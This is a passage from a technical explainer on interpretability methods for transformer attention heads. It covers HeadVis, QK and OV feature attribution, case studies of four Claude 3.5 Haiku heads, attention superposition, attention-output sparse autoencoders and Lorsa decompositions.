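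Selecting a head opens example texts, sorted into ten bands by the head's largest attention weight. The colour of each token shows the most attention it gives to any one source, and hovering over it shows which sources it attends to. Pressing a key switches the colours to the most attention each token receives. According to the notes in Anthropic's code repository, these maxima exclude the first row and column of each pattern. Without this exclusion, an attention sink at the first token could put almost any text in the top band. The lower bands are worth checking too, because the strongest examples may all come from one of a head's behaviours.

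A separate panel lists the destination and source tokens with the highest average attention. HeadVis also applies PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs. It selects the token pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors, using the same measure of length as an output-weighted pattern, and plots one point per pair. Separate clusters suggest that the head has separate behaviours but do not prove it, because the clusters may differ in directions that have no effect on the attention scores. A single cluster does not prove that the head has only one behaviour, because PCA may leave out the directions in which its behaviours differ.

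Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how language models work internally, added HeadVis in June 2026. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Readers can look up any of these heads without running code. Lin and Chanin's example is an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which they found by sorting the model's 192 heads by induction score. In a text about a beetle called *Glenea anticepunctata*, orange lines run from each piece of the name to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Grey lines show which later tokens attend to the selected one. Users can also download the data.

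Every page uses text from one dataset, a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The Pile's documents date from before chat assistants became common, so the pages for a chat model such as Gemma-3-27B-IT may not show what its heads do in a conversation.

Anthropic's open release contains the complete browser interface, but only outlines of the two programs behind it, one that prepares the data and one that answers live requests. The outlines specify the file formats but leave the functions empty. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to fill them in for the chosen model, and does not maintain the code. The release also lacks two features of the internal version: typing in a new text to see a head's attention on it, and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The interface has a place for the first, but users have to write the code that runs the model.

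### Explaining an attention score with features

HeadVis can also break down a single attention score to show why a head reads one token from another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this QK attribution. It needs a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. At the destination $i$ this gives

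$$x_i = \sum_m a^{(i)}_m f_m + b + e_i,$$

where $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $a^{(i)}_m$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The source token has a sum of the same form. The score is the product of the two sums with the QK circuit between them, so multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

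$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a^{(i)}_m\, a^{(j)}_n\, \frac{f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e.$$

The fraction measures how well query feature $m$ matches key feature $n$ in this head. It depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, while the activities depend on the text.

In the running example, the score from "Smith" to "John" is 0.69. Suppose two features are active at each token:

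| Feature at "Smith" | Feature at "John" | Activities | Match | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | First name | 2 × 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Surname | Token is "John" | 2 × 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Token is "Smith" | First name | 1 × 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Token is "Smith" | Token is "John" | 1 × 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Terms with the constant | | | | 0.04 |
| Terms with the error | | | | −0.10 |
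| Total | | | | 0.69 |

The largest term pairs a surname with a first name, so this head probably looks for the first name that goes with a surname.

OV attribution does the same for what the head writes. It pairs features at the source token with features at the destination that the head's output strengthens or weakens. Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of a link between two features as

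$$a^{(j)}_n\, a^{(i)}_m\, \bigl(f_m^{\top} W_O W_V f_n\bigr)\, A_{ij},$$

where $n$ is now the feature that the head reads and $m$ the one that it affects in the next layer. This is much like the signed contribution to a logit, with a feature's direction in place of the unembedding direction. If the head turns "first name" into a push of −3 against a feature that predicts "John", and the activities are 1.5 and 1, the term is 1.5 × 1 × (−3) × 0.2 = −0.9. Because the target can be any feature, the method also works for heads whose effect on the output passes through later layers.

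Kamath and colleagues studied attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of these heads, the model suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required editing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, which suggests that other heads had compensated by attending to different tokens.

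The method also found heads that check whether two things fit together. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and one group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the features match. If the prompt has "red" instead, a second group attends to "banana" because the features do not match, and the model answers "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries flipped the answer. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, so their role is not limited to colours or fruit.

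### What QK attribution leaves out

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. At "Smith", the start token's score of 1.95 leaves "John" with a weight of 0.2. If the start token's score were 0, "John" would have a weight of 0.5, but the table above would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every source token, but finding the important competitors still takes manual work. A head can use this competition to attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it is not, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does. Anthropic's HeadVis studies examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect this kind of rule.

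Error terms can also hide where a feature comes from. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and a "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how that feature arose, because error terms obscured much of the information coming from other tokens. The dictionary has no features for the information that rotary position embeddings add, and the "Aunt Sally" study left the effect of position for later work.

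The dictionary also takes a lot of computation to train. HeadVis uses one with 10 million features, trained on several layers together. Users of the open version have to find or train a dictionary before they can use either type of attribution. The open library *SAELens* supplies some.

Franco and colleagues use the QK matrix itself instead of a trained dictionary. A standard decomposition splits the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Their method finds which earlier components wrote along these directions, then removes those contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because it tests the weight rather than the score, it accounts for competition between tokens. A language model could describe 63% of the resulting signals in GPT-2 Small better than chance, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions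 Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another method that needs no trained dictionary.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic tested HeadVis on four heads, which became progressively harder to explain.

The first head performs a loose form of induction. Its strongest attention in one poem came from the second part of the word "gleam", which had not occurred before. Hovering over it showed that the head was attending to the line break after "dream". The attention pattern alone suggested a rule based on rhyme, and the attributions confirmed it. The query-side feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction, so the head differs from an ordinary induction head only in what determines where it attends. Other heads in the model match words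 across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it misses these matches.

Earlier work had described the second head as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Its strongest examples showed two more behaviours. The tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same for long words such as "interpret" and "ability". Anthropic's researchers could see all three behaviours in the attention patterns without further analysis, and PCA separated them into distinct clusters for the queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers saw.

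Even here, the year examples suggested too broad a rule, that the head responds to any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by testing every year, since neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown it.

The third head was known to attend to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its purpose. PCA showed one continuous cloud, but the attributions were more useful. They showed that in questions, in code for classifying sentiment and in dialogue between two speakers, the head matched a feature meaning roughly "about to mention the relevant item" with one that marked the item, then copied the item. Different features were active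 in each case, but the head's key matrix mapped several of them to similar keys, even though they were almost unrelated in the residual stream. The same check on the line-width head's year behaviour found only features about years.

Anthropic's best guess is that the third head has a single, general role of finding what the model is about to repeat. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of examples, and "relevant item" is vague enough to fit almost anything a head might copy. A grader could test a precise description against every example in the dataset.

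The attention patterns were least informative for the fourth head. Its top tokens were mostly places, with some people and sports teams, and it attended between them with no obvious rule. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head avoids attending between items that belong together. Anthropic's researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

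The head's weights create this behaviour. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The similarity between the head's queries and keys is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and other cities. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

The head's behaviour was harder to explain in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution found a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had put it there by attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Nobody could have found this explanation from the word "a" alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median for 51 other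 African countries was only 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". Some of the head's other examples do not involve places, and Anthropic does not consider same-set suppression a complete account of the head.

This investigation relied on both features missing from the open release. The researchers found the rule by typing in test sentences, and found the earlier head by ranking heads on their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso". Users of other models can do both with a few lines of TransformerLens code.

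### When a head is the wrong unit

L10H2 and the line-width head are polysemantic, meaning that each has several unrelated behaviours. These behaviours need not interfere with one another, because a head can write each in a different direction. If the line-width head writes (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for split words, later components can respond to each separately. A feed-forward neuron can write in only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to distinguish its meanings. The most direct way to confirm that the line-width head is polysemantic would be to split it into three heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce its output. Anthropic had not done this when it released HeadVis.

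The opposite problem occurs when several heads share one behaviour. Suppose two heads read the same token, and one writes (1, 2) while the other writes (1, −2). Together they write (2, 0), because the second entries cancel. Someone studying either head alone would see a large second entry that has no effect in the full model. Researchers use the term "attention superposition" for a layer that fits more behaviours than it has heads by spreading them across heads in this way.

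In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found indirect evidence in an 18-layer model that a behaviour can be spread across several heads. They trained replacement layers called multi-token transcoders, whose features travel between tokens using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the layer usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. The features also became harder to interpret and more often linked unrelated tokens. A separate experiment suggested that some behaviours extend over more than one layer. They call these results preliminary, and a less accurate replacement layer is weaker evidence than a behaviour traced through several heads.

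In May 2026, Anthropic still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in several together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from October 2026, comes closer to showing one. It splits a model's weights into small components that can extend across heads. In the attention layers, these components were interpretable and usually covered several heads. The detailed examples include attention to the previous token and two grammatical behaviours. This is good evidence that several heads can jointly produce one behaviour, but it may not fully match the case Anthropic described, because previous-token attention is also easy to recognise in single heads.

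### Dictionaries for attention outputs

Alternatively, researchers can study a whole layer's output and ignore the boundaries between heads. Kissane and colleagues joined the weighted sums of values from all twelve heads in a GPT-2 Small layer, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. Each feature's direction has 768 entries, 64 for each head. The lengths of these twelve pieces show which heads produce the feature. If the pieces for three heads have lengths of 6, 2 and 2 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 60%.

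The method that splits a logit into one signed amount for each source token can also split a feature's activity. A display can therefore show which tokens activated the feature, regardless of which heads carried the information. Human raters could interpret an average of about 80% of the features in a sample of 30 from each layer.

Kissane and colleagues used these features to answer a question about the "Mary and John" task. Wang and colleagues had found that earlier heads pass the name movers information about the position of the repeated name, but had not determined exactly what that information was. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it is whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the dictionary, by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed the names, their absolute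 positions and the distance between them, but kept their order around "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

The main objection is that these dictionaries start from the heads' outputs, which the model computes after the attention weights. They can show what information arrived and where it came from, but not why the heads attended to those positions. They also reproduce the layer's output imperfectly. In layer 8, for example, replacing the real output with the reconstruction recovered 76% of the loss increase caused by zeroing it. Raters could interpret only 60% of the features sampled from that layer.

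### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the heads themselves. Their method, Lorsa, trains a new layer with thousands of small heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each small head reads one number from each source token and writes along one fixed direction. At each position, only the most active ones contribute:

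| Model | Original heads per layer | Small heads per layer | Active at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

The activity of a small head is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a single number that can be negative. A plot of the terms $A_{ij} v_j$ shows how much each source token raises or lowers the head's activity. He and colleagues call this a z pattern. Since the head writes in only one direction, a z pattern is a complete signed account of its output and needs no choice of output token.

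Many of the small heads are narrower versions of known types. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for "you", and corresponds almost equally to two of the original heads. About a quarter of the small heads combine work from several original ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. The 2026 conference version of the paper adds induction heads that match characters within tokens.

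He et al. compared how well a language model could explain Lorsa heads and attention-output features. Across 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15. Lorsa's advantage over an output dictionary is that each of its units has its own attention weights to examine, not that the units are easier to name.

In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added Lorsa for Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia's diagrams of how a model reaches an answer (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). Selecting one of Lorsa's small heads in a diagram shows its z patterns and the query and key features that best explain where it attends.

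Lorsa's small heads share their query and key matrices in groups of 64 or 128, so the heads in a group have identical attention patterns. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it doubtful whether each head can be understood independently. Giving each head its own, smaller matrices made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Most of the small heads are never active. The method also treats each layer separately, so it cannot find a behaviour that two layers share.

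Lorsa learns to match the original heads' output without having to reproduce their calculation, so it could get nearly the right output by attending to different tokens. Anyone using it to explain the model should compare its attention patterns with those of the original heads. Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem by reusing the original patterns, but they don't explain them.

Anthropic's objection applies to all three methods. Each unit can write in only one direction, so the methods split a general rule such as "copy whatever comes next" into hundreds of units for "you", surnames, abbreviations and so on. The original head may be a simpler description of copying. The third head in the HeadVis study could be a similar case, if it does have one general job.

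Where a head attends may be equally hard to break down into simple parts. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions, but could not match the originals well with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not improve it.

Anthropic suggests trying these methods first on early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a good test, because a successful decomposition should separate years, split words and line breaks into three units that together reproduce the head's output.
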